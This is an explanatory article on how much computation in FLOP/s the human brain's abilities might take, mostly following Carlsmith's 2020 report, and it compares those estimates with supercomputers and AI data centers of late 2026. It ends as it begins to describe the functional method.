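# Comparing the computing power of supercomputers and the human brain, and whether AI could need less than the brain uses

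## What it means to compare a computer with a brain

Scientists have tried since at least the 1950s to measure the work of the human brain in the units used for computers. Today the usual unit is the floating point operation per second, or FLOP/s, which measures how fast a machine does arithmetic. People use such figures mainly to forecast artificial intelligence. If they knew how much computing power the brain's abilities require and how fast computers were improving, they could estimate when a machine would have enough power to match a person. The published figures for the brain differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). People also disagree about whether the brain's figure is the right target, since a machine might reach the same abilities with much less computation, or need much more to acquire them.

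The classic version of the forecast comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, presents it as a graph. Years run along the bottom and computing power runs up the side, on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, so exponential growth appears as a straight rising line. A horizontal line marks the level of the brain, and the forecast is the year in which the two lines meet.

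Suppose computers of some kind perform C FLOP/s today, this number doubles every d years, and the brain's level is B. The lines on the graph then meet after d × log₂(B/C) years. Much of the argument's appeal comes from the logarithm, which shrinks errors. With a doubling time of 18 months, a brain figure that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only five years. But the range that Carlsmith found plausible spans a factor of ten thousand, which moves the date by twenty years. The choice of computer matters about as much. In 2020, by Carlsmith's figures, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 performed about 10^14 FLOP/s, while the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at about $1 billion, performed about 4×10^17. A forecast based on the graphics chip gives a date well over a decade later than one based on Fugaku.

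The argument from the graph also assumes that human-level ability arrives when the hardware does. A fast computer is useless without the right program, which may be very hard to write. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this, and their case does not rest on the graph alone. Moravec argued that a lack of computing power was holding AI back in his time, and Kurzweil gave a whole chapter of his 2005 book to software.

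### Operations and neurons

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores as significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. For example, multiplying 3.2×10^4 by 1.5×10^2 takes one FLOP. The plural, also FLOP, measures a total amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures a rate, just as liters measure an amount of water and liters per second measure its flow. Running a finished AI system takes a certain number of FLOP/s for as long as it works, while producing the system takes a total number of FLOP.

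The brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialize in sending and receiving signals. A neuron typically receives signals on branching extensions called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fiber with many endings. There the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and make the next cell more or less likely to fire. The junction between the two cells is called a synapse. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, according to a shorter companion piece by Carlsmith (2020), *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. Modelers often represent the effect of a spike at a given synapse as one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience. Most estimates of the brain's computing power count the arrivals of spikes at synapses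 and assign some amount of computation to each arrival, which Carlsmith calls a spike through synapse.

The result is a brain estimate, meaning a figure for the FLOP/s that would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. Carlsmith found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, mostly based on such counts. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21. These are the judgments of a philosopher who consulted more than thirty experts. The field has no consensus, and he warns that the experts he reached may have leaned toward low figures.

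FLOP/s also don't measure how well a computer stores information and moves it to where the arithmetic happens. As Carlsmith understands it, memory or communication often limits AI and brain modeling. Eugene Izhikevich, who built a large brain simulation, did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes a machine with adequate memory and communication, so his estimates alone don't show which actual computers could do a brain's work.

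### Three questions behind one line

People who compare a computer with an estimate of the brain's computing power may want to know how much computation is enough to run a system with human-level ability, what the minimum is, or how much it takes to create such a system. The graph has a single horizontal line for all three amounts.

Carlsmith uses the example of a bridge to distinguish knowing that an amount is enough from knowing the smallest amount that would work. Someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river and knows of only one like it, which contains, say, 100,000 bricks. The builder knows that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need only 20,000. The builder can't tell, having studied one bridge without working out the limits of bridge-building.

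The human brain is the only known system that can do the full range of tasks humans do. A sound estimate of its computing power therefore gives an upper limit on the minimum needed for those tasks, but doesn't show how much less might be enough. In principle, one working example is enough to show that a given amount of computing power suffices. To show that a smaller amount could never suffice, one would have to rule out every program that might use it. It is hard to see how anyone would do that for a task such as reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature*, which is one of Carlsmith's examples. He notes the same asymmetry throughout his study.

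Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, expected that at least some tasks use most of the brain's resources and that the brain does them nearly as efficiently as any method could. If he is right, a machine that can do everything a person can do would need roughly as much computing power as the brain. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim. Even if it is true, it applies only to those tasks, and a system could be enormously capable without being able to do them.

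Creating a system takes computation too, separate from the computation needed to run it. In machine learning, developers train a system by running it repeatedly and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, instead of writing out the finished program. Training compute, the total FLOP used to produce a system, is therefore far larger than the computation in a single use. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played about 5 million games against itself in training.

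Suppose a system needed 10^15 FLOP for each second of work and a billion times that amount in total for its training. A computer that performs 10^15 FLOP/s could run the finished system in real time but would need more than thirty years to train it. The ratio for an image classifier may not apply to a human-level system, so the example shows only that creating a system can take far more computing than running it.

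Training weakens the old objection about software, though, because it turns computation and data into programs that nobody would know how to write by hand. A forecast that includes training compute therefore includes some of the difficulty of getting the software, a difficulty the original graph left out.

Once these questions are separated, the point at which computers match the brain's estimated computing power matters less than it seemed to. A computer that matches a sound estimate has enough processing power to run a human-level system, but it also needs the program and enough memory. Matching the brain isn't a requirement either, since a more efficient program might have run on a smaller machine years earlier.

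### Is any number of FLOP/s equivalent to a brain?

Moravec, Kurzweil and many later writers speak of hardware "equivalent" to the human brain. Carlsmith uses his bridge analogy to show the problem with this word. If the old bridge is made of steel, builders can still make a new one of bricks, but no one can say how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to without specifying what the bricks are supposed to achieve. Horsepower gives a definite comparison because a horse and an engine both deliver mechanical work, which can be measured in the same way for each, whereas a brain delivers no floating point arithmetic that anyone could measure.

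Carlsmith identifies four things people might mean by equivalence, and none gives a clear number. The first is the FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method, but this is the minimum again, which can't be determined from one example. The second requires the machine to work as a brain does, and the figure then depends on how closely. In a 2008 study of simulating whole brains, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave estimates from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. The third is the FLOP/s needed by a system that realistic engineering or training could find, which leaves open what those methods can find. The fourth is some other analogy with man-made computers, which Carlsmith thinks either reduces to a requirement about tasks or brain-likeness, or brings problems of its own.

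A skeptic can go further and call the comparison meaningless, because brains do not perform floating point operations and so have no FLOP/s to measure. Brains also have no standard clock, work in parallel on a vast scale, use signals that are partly analog and noisy, and keep long-term memory in the same place as processing, whereas an ordinary computer separates the two.

A computer and a brain can be compared by the tasks they perform, even if their internal operations are not equivalent. Carlsmith treats a task as a relation between inputs and outputs. For example, the input might be a description of a complex software problem, and the output might be code that solves it, produced within an hour. A computer with a given budget of FLOP/s either can or cannot do this, even though a person's brain produces the same code using spikes and chemicals. The brain provides evidence about how large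 a budget would be enough, and its inner workings need not resemble arithmetic to do so.

This answers the charge that the comparison is meaningless, but it assumes that computers can in principle perform the brain's cognitive tasks, which Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, among others, have disputed. It also covers only performance, so a FLOP/s budget for tasks doesn't establish whether a system that matched all the brain's outputs would be conscious.

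The skeptic's remaining objection is that we may not know enough about the brain to estimate its computing power. Such an estimate requires judging which of the brain's physical details affect its outputs, and neuroscience is poorly placed to judge that. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor whose every internal state they could observe and alter. They found interesting patterns in the data but could not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. If those methods did not reveal the organization of a chip that engineers designed and fully understand, estimates that depend on a similar understanding of the brain should have wide margins of error.

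### The machines at the end of 2026

Figures for computers are much more certain, but they do not all measure the same thing. Since 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked supercomputers by their speed at solving a large system of linear equations, a test called High Performance Linpack. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, is first in the list of 16 November 2026, with 2.198 exaFLOP/s, or about 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s (TOP500, 2026). The top ten machines are the same as in June, when El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was second with 1.809 exaFLOP/s (TOP500, 2026).

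These scores are for 64-bit arithmetic, in which each number is stored as 64 binary digits, enough for about sixteen significant decimal digits. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, which allows roughly one significant digit. Many scientific simulations need the longer numbers because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, work fairly well with short ones. Circuits for short numbers are also smaller and use less energy, so a chip can hold more of them and do more operations each second.

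Scores at different precisions can't be converted at a fixed rate. TOP500 also publishes results for a mixed-precision test, in which machines can do much of the work with shorter numbers. According to the June TOP500 (2026) announcement, El Capitan reached 16.7 exaFLOP/s on this test, 9.2 times its 64-bit score. The ratio was 24.4 for SoftBank's CHIE-4 and only 3.6 for LineShine, which lacks special circuits for low-precision work. LineShine beats El Capitan on the 64-bit test, but its mixed-precision score of 7.92 exaFLOP/s is less than half of El Capitan's. Ratings of AI machines also depend on the length of the numbers used. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) gives two figures for one planned system, 524 exaFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and 1,000 exaFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers. Both are company claims, not measurements.

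Nvidia's H100 is a common reference for AI chips. It performs up to 1,979 teraFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, or about 2×10^15 FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing for AI. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue and the newer B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch still uses the H100 as its unit for measuring data centers.

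The largest AI data center by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projected that it would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, or about 2.2×10^21 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Later figures suggest a similar number, nearly 1.2 million. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100 equivalents, and in November Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put that site at 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The largest by electrical power is the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 for Colossus 2.

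Data center figures and supercomputer scores also measure different things. Epoch adds up the maximum rated speeds of all the chips in a data center, while TOP500 reports the speed a machine reached on a test (LineShine reached about 80 percent of its rated maximum). Operators may also divide a data center among many separate jobs, so a single program may not be able to use the full total.

The table compares these machines with four levels from Carlsmith's study: the two ends of his plausible range, the 10^15 he thought was probably enough, and the 10^21 he thought the task was unlikely to exceed. The last four columns divide the machine's speed by each level, so a value above 1 means the machine is faster.

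| Machine and type of figure | FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 | 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chip, 8-bit, rated | 2.0×10^15 | 200 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| El Capitan, 64-bit, measured | 1.8×10^18 | 180,000 | 1,800 | 18 | 0.002 |
| El Capitan, mixed precision, measured | 1.7×10^19 | 1.7 million | 17,000 | 170 | 0.02 |
| LineShine, 64-bit, measured | 2.2×10^18 | 220,000 | 2,200 | 22 | 0.002 |
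| LineShine, mixed precision, measured | 7.9×10^18 | 790,000 | 7,900 | 79 | 0.008 |
| Colossus 2, 8-bit, rated, estimated | 2.2×10^21 | 220 million | 2.2 million | 22,000 | 2.2 |

Precision matters mainly when a machine's speed is close to the estimated requirement. One H100 has twice the speed that Carlsmith thought was probably enough, and Colossus 2 has about twice the speed that he thought the task was unlikely to exceed. If a human-level system needed 64-bit numbers, and these slowed both machines by a factor of about nine, as they do El Capitan, both would be slower than those estimates. Carlsmith's definition of a FLOP does not specify the number of digits, so it does not settle whether the machines are fast enough. The two supercomputers exceed 10^17 FLOP/s by a wide margin even in 64-bit arithmetic.

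Moving data may be the more serious limit. TOP500 also ranks computers by HPCG, a test that resembles data-intensive practical work more closely than Linpack does. LineShine leads that ranking too, with 22 petaFLOP/s, which is 1 percent of its main score. If a human-level system's workload resembled HPCG, LineShine would supply about 2.2×10^16 FLOP/s, still more than 10^15 but less than 10^17.

With that reservation, computers passed the levels that Carlsmith considers most plausible some time ago, as he noted in 2020. If his range is right and human-level AI has yet to arrive, the cause must be something other than the speed of the largest machines, such as missing software or the computation needed for training.

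## Estimates from counting neurons and synapses

Carlsmith reached his plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s by estimating how often spikes arrive at synapses, assigning a number of arithmetic operations to each arrival, and considering whether other processes in the brain would add much to the total. He calls this the mechanistic method because it starts from the brain's biological mechanisms, and he gives it more weight than any other kind of evidence.

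Simulating those mechanisms in full would mean following individual molecules. The method avoids this by assuming that a process inside a cell affects a person's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduced each cell's signals, given the signals it received, would then reproduce the cell's contribution even if it left out most of the chemistry. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, writes the total as a sum:

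brain estimate = standard neuron signaling + learning + other signaling (each in FLOP/s)

Standard neuron signaling includes both the effect of spikes at synapses and the process that determines whether a neuron fires.

### Spikes arriving at synapses

An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons have 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in total. The average firing rate is harder to establish. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used that as the typical rate. Recordings from living animals usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second.

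The best evidence for a low average firing rate is the brain's energy supply. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated how much energy spikes use and how many the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, could sustain. His estimate was 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 if he chose every assumption to underestimate the energy spikes use. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. Averages from recordings may also be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex rarely fire.

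Carlsmith therefore uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. But Lennie's calculation is for the cortex, which has only 10 to 20 billion of the brain's neurons, and some cells elsewhere, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, are known to be active. The experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use averages of 1 to 10 spikes per second. A rate of 10 would raise the top of his range to 10^18 FLOP/s.

The amount of arithmetic an arriving spike requires depends on what the spike does. In the simplest model, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, which takes one addition and no multiplication, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The numbers can also have few bits. One study found that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, or about 26 distinguishable levels, and another suggested that some synapses may have only two levels. Carlsmith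 guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. If so, the 8-bit ratings of AI chips are a reasonable basis for comparison, at least for this part of the brain's work.

Real synapses are more complicated. A spike releases chemicals only some of the time, with a probability below 10 percent at some terminals and above 90 percent at others. The effect on the receiving cell also rises and fades over time. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who works on brain-inspired circuits, allotted 40 FLOP to this time course in 2010, while two of the experts thought that a model could summarize it with little computation or ignore it. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP, which doesn't come from a measurement, covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a safety margin for complications that nobody has identified yet.

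The arithmetic is then:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The synapse count and the firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of ten. The number of FLOP assigned to each spike arriving at a synapse is uncertain by a factor of 100, which is half of the total uncertainty in orders of magnitude.

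The calculation counts no operations for a synapse between spikes. Many brain simulations, however, update every synapse at fixed intervals. With intervals of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and each update may take several FLOP. Carlsmith regards the extra work as an engineering problem rather than something the brain's abilities require. A large 2009 simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues updated its synapses only when spikes arrived. But if synapses change in important ways between spikes, Carlsmith's figures are too low by a few orders of magnitude.

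### Working out when neurons fire

A simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires, which can take roughly as much computation as simulating the synapses. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, but a program may have to check every neuron a thousand times a second, whereas on Carlsmith's figures a synapse receives at most about one spike per second. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10^11 neurons again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The match suggests that neurons don't dominate the total, but it doesn't confirm the synapse estimate, because the neuron estimate covers a different part of the computation and depends on its own choice of model.

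Neuroscientists have many models of the neuron. One of the simplest is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, used in artificial neural networks, which adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Izhikevich's model is more realistic and uses two equations. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from the 1950s, describes how ions flowing through the cell membrane produce a spike. More detailed models divide the neuron's branches into many compartments, each with its own voltage. Hay and colleagues published one in 2011 for a large cell in the cortex, and in 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to imitate this kind of model. The table gives Carlsmith's estimates of how much computing power each would need. He marks the figure for Hay and colleagues as especially rough.

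| Model of one neuron | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, updated every 10 milliseconds | 0.1 | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 13,000 | 1.3×10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 1.2 million | 1.2×10^17 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, artificial network | 2×10^7 | 2×10^10 | 2×10^21 |
| Hay and colleagues, many compartments | 10^10 | 10^13 | 10^24 |

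The estimate for the brain therefore depends heavily on how simple a model can be and still perform the neuron's function. Carlsmith thinks that even the one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, and his impression is that many computational neuroscientists with a view agree. He uses that model as his upper limit.

Part of his case is that simple models predict the responses of real neurons fairly well. Researchers can test this in the retina by controlling the light coming in and recording the spikes going out. One simple model's predictions had an 80 percent correlation with retinal neurons' responses to a film. The neurons' responses to repeated showings had a correlation of 85 to 90 percent with each other, so a better model could have improved the predictions only slightly. For pyramidal cells, a common type of neuron in the cortex, simple models predicted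 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes.

The pyramidal-cell results are weaker evidence than they look. The experimenters kept the cells in a dish and injected current directly into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites. Nobody knows how accurate a prediction has to be, either. Carlsmith points out that a program might predict the volume and turn-taking of a conversation very well without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

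Dendrites are the main reason to suspect that neurons do more than these models allow. They can produce their own spikes, and two inputs arriving together on a branch can have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. In one experiment with living animals, dendrites produced spikes five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason why dendrites might still take little compute to model. If each addition takes one FLOP and each nonlinear operation, such as deciding whether a sum has passed a threshold, takes 10, then a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 FLOP to model without dendrites. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear operation before passing the result to the cell body, the model takes 1,120 FLOP, only 11 percent more.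 A branching tree can't have more junctions than inputs, so on these assumptions the FLOP count can grow by a factor of about 11 at most.

The argument works best if the model already updates every input at every time step. It is weaker for Carlsmith's estimate, which counts only arriving spikes. If each of the 1,000 inputs receives one spike per second, the neuron performs an average of one addition per millisecond. Evaluating 100 branches every millisecond could multiply the computation needed by more than 100. Paul Christiano suggested that a program could avoid this by collecting inputs over a longer period and calculating the resulting spikes all at once, but it is unclear how well this would work for branches whose behavior depends on precise timing.

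The work of Beniaguev and colleagues is the strongest evidence for a much higher figure. They fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell and trained artificial networks to predict its output. A network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer explained 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage and predicted its spikes at one-millisecond resolution. When they removed the effects of one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so the difficulty seems to come mostly from those receptors.

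The seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for every millisecond of the cell's activity, or 2×10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2×10^21 FLOP/s, close to the full rated 8-bit speed of Colossus 2. This assumes that every neuron in the brain is as complicated as a large cortical cell. If only the 10 to 20 billion neurons of the cortex are that complicated, the total is 2×10^20 to 4×10^20 FLOP/s, still thousands of times higher than Carlsmith's range.

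He gives several reasons not to treat this as the brain's requirement. Beniaguev and colleagues thought that a smaller network could probably do the same job. They also tried to reproduce the voltage and individual spikes very precisely, and the brain's abilities may not depend on such precision. The network imitated a simulated neuron rather than a living one. A system can also be hard to predict without doing useful computation. Forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, even though the hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test in which a single living neuron would be taught a task that such a network can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Christiano was very skeptical that a neuron could do it. If one did, it would seriously weaken the case for simple models.

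### Learning and other signals

The count so far leaves out learning, but a machine would also have to match people's ability to learn new tasks. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for learning each time a spike passes through a synapse, the same range as for the signal itself.

Researchers don't agree on how the brain learns, so Carlsmith looks at how much computation known methods would take. In Hebbian learning, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial networks, calculates how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weight to reduce it. It takes about twice as much computation per step as running the network without learning. In a model by Benna and Fusi (2016), each synapse has several internal variables that change at different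 speeds, so that new memories don't immediately overwrite old ones. By a very uncertain estimate, this multiplies the computation needed by 2 to 30. Some more elaborate methods would take far more, but Carlsmith had not heard anyone argue that the brain uses them.

Many of the physical changes involved in learning are also slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines, the small protrusions where many synapses form, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Even if each such change took a lot of computation, it would add little to an estimate based on 10^14 spikes through synapses per second. But slow changes may depend on fast ones, and some forms of learning depend on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes. Konrad Kording also suggested that the brain might adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the membrane. The brain has many more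 ion channels than synapses, so an estimate based on synapses would then be too low. Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

He adds nothing to his estimate for other kinds of signaling, though he doesn't consider them unimportant. Neuropeptides, for instance, are molecules that diffuse between cells and can change how whole circuits behave. But a nerve terminal may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them, and they act on groups of cells, so a program could represent their effect with comparatively few operations.

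Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are harder to account for. They are about as numerous as neurons, and some respond to activity at individual synapses within a few hundred milliseconds. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes appear to keep track of failed actions and trigger a change in behavior. If modeling the average glial cell took as much computation as modeling the average neuron, including glia would roughly double the total at most, a small change in a range that spans a factor of ten thousand. Glia also use little energy. One study estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 percent as much as a neuron. But an astrocyte may have far more connections than a neuron, in which case a comparison by number of cells understates the computation needed to model it.

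Direct electrical connections between neurons could also raise the estimate. They are less common than chemical synapses, but signals can pass through them continuously. If a program had to update them every millisecond, each would need 1,000 times as many updates as a synapse that receives one spike per second. Unless they were at least 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses, they would account for most of the computation. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because experts seem to think their role is minor.

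Even if signals at synapses, neuron firing and learning each required 10^17 FLOP/s, the total would be only 3×10^17. He rounds to the nearest order of magnitude, so his upper figure stays at 10^17.

### Where the rival figures come from

Most published estimates use the same kind of multiplication and, as Carlsmith observes, differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates. They can't confirm one another, because a flaw in the approach would make them all wrong. Nick Bostrom's 1998 estimate shows the effect of the firing rate. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at every synapse, and 5 bits per signal. These multiply to 2.5×10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second. With 0.1 to 1 signals per second and nothing else changed, the result is 2.5×10^14 to 2.5×10^15.

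The table applies the same substitution to estimates by computer scientist Ralph Merkle, physicist Max Tegmark, Kurzweil and Sarpeshkar. The authors counted different things, including bits, calculations and FLOP, so the totals are only roughly comparable.

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per spike | Published total | Total at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
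| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5×10^14 | 100 | 5 | 10^17 | 2.5×10^14 to 2.5×10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2×10^16 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 (upper bound) | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 | 10^19 | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4×10^14 | 5 | 50 | 6×10^16 | 1.2×10^15 to 1.2×10^16 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

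All the revised totals fall between 10^13 and 10^17. Kurzweil's 2005 figure changes the most. He allowed 1,000 calculations per spike for complicated effects in dendrites, ten times Carlsmith's upper figure, but his original total was so far above 10^17 because of the firing rate he assumed.

The figures in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of whole brain emulation depend on how detailed the simulation is, rather than on firing rates. A model of only the average activity of groups of neurons needs 10^15 FLOP/s, and a model of individual spiking neurons needs 10^18. Simulating the metabolome, the chemicals involved in the cell's metabolism, takes 10^25. Simulating the states of protein complexes takes 10^27, and simulating the random behavior of single molecules takes 10^43.

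These figures are compatible with an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s because each is for a simulation at a different level of detail. Someone who thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the brain's abilities can agree that simulating every molecule would take 10^43. People disagree about how much detail those abilities depend on. In an informal poll at Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop, the consensus seemed to be somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome, which would take between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Most of that range is far above Carlsmith's, but he notes that people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are unlikely to be a representative group.

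Even the figure for spiking neurons is higher than his, largely because it assumes updates at fixed intervals. The inputs appear to be 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates per second. Their product is 10^19 FLOP per second, but the published figure is 10^18, a discrepancy Carlsmith also noticed. If the program updated each synapse only when a spike arrived, 0.1 to 1 times per second, the same number of synapses and FLOP per update would give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second.

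Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, reached about 10^21 FLOP/s in 2015 by including computations that dendrites and other parts of the neuron might perform. That is about 10^10 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons, or 10,000 times the most that Carlsmith allows. It is also within a factor of two of the figure from Beniaguev and colleagues, but both estimates depend on treating a single neuron as a substantial computer, so their closeness adds little support to either. Others have reached 10^21 by counting proteins or microtubules, the tiny tubes that help give a cell its shape. These estimates depend on the structures computing something relevant to thought, which is disputed.

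Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, suggest that groups of neurons store and process information in long patterns of repeated firing. They converted the activity of such a brain into floating point operations in two ways, based on the output of a single spike and on how much memory the brain can operate on per unit of time, and got maximum estimates of 1.72×10^18 and 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s. With 86 billion neurons, that is 20 to 73 million FLOP/s per neuron, well above the 1 million at the top of Carlsmith's range.

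The neurons in Ma and Guo's simulations also fire very often. In a group of ten meant to show how the brain might store memories, they fired 167 times per second on average, which is more than the brain as a whole could sustain according to Lennie's energy figures. If each spike counts as a fixed amount of arithmetic, such a rate gives a total at least a hundred times higher than Carlsmith's rates would. Ma and Guo say that their design is poorly suited to floating point operations and that the brain needs a different measure. Their figures estimate the most a hypothetical brain might be capable of, and give little reason to think that human abilities require so much.

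*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), which estimates how much machine computation a civilization's energy supply could support, uses a lower figure for the brain of 10^16 FLOP/s, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17. Sharma takes these values from earlier reviews. He attributes the range to dendrites, glia and slower chemical signals, which he says add orders of magnitude to a count of spikes at synapses. Carlsmith examined the same mechanisms and concluded that glia and slower signals probably add little, but dendrites might add a great deal.

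### How much confidence the range deserves

Carlsmith concludes overall that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is below 10 percent. These probabilities are degrees of belief, and there is no set of past cases from which to calculate how often such estimates are right. For the type of brain model he considered most closely, his median estimate is also about 10^15, the middle of his range on a logarithmic scale.

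Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the brain's abilities require more than 10^21, partly because of separate evidence from physical limits on energy. The estimates from Dettmers and from Beniaguev and colleagues are close to 10^21, so he doesn't dismiss them. He also finds the reasons to go below 10^13 more convincing than the reasons to go above 10^17.

Expert opinion plays a large part in these estimates. Carlsmith names 33 people he consulted, 25 of them in neuroscience and the rest in fields such as physics and computer science. With the experts' approval, he published notes on many of the conversations. He gave weight to their intuitions and speculations, and to some factual claims he had not checked.

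He interviewed people who had relevant knowledge and were willing to discuss it, without trying to find a representative sample. Some were recommended by other interviewees, and some had connections, occasionally distant, to his professional circles. He therefore warns that the experts may have leaned toward low figures. People who consider the question meaningless or hopeless have less reason to accept an interview about it, so the range of opinion among neuroscientists may be wider than he reports.

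The experts he did reach disagreed. Anthony Zador thought that very simple models of neurons, or something like them, capture what matters. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate a worm, thought this unlikely and preferred to plan for the most demanding case. Several experts admitted that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling, the tradition a person trained in, or a wish for one's own research to matter.

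Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers start from simple models that have had some success and add detail only when evidence shows it is needed, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and want proof before they leave anything out. Proof either way is rarely available, because researchers can't yet record or control all of a neuron's inputs in a living brain and often don't know what task the neuron is helping to perform. Carlsmith argues that people who need an estimate now should ask which answer is more likely, not which has been proved. By that standard, ignorance about dendrites or learning justifies a wide range but doesn't by itself justify a high figure.

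## Estimates from machines that imitate or simulate parts of the brain

Counting spikes leaves open how much of what neurons do matters for a person's abilities. Another approach starts from a job that both a machine and a part of the brain can do. If a program processes images as well as the retina does, for example, its computing needs suggest how much computation the retina's job takes. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. The calculation is a single division:

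brain estimate = FLOP/s of the machine ÷ share of the brain that does the same job

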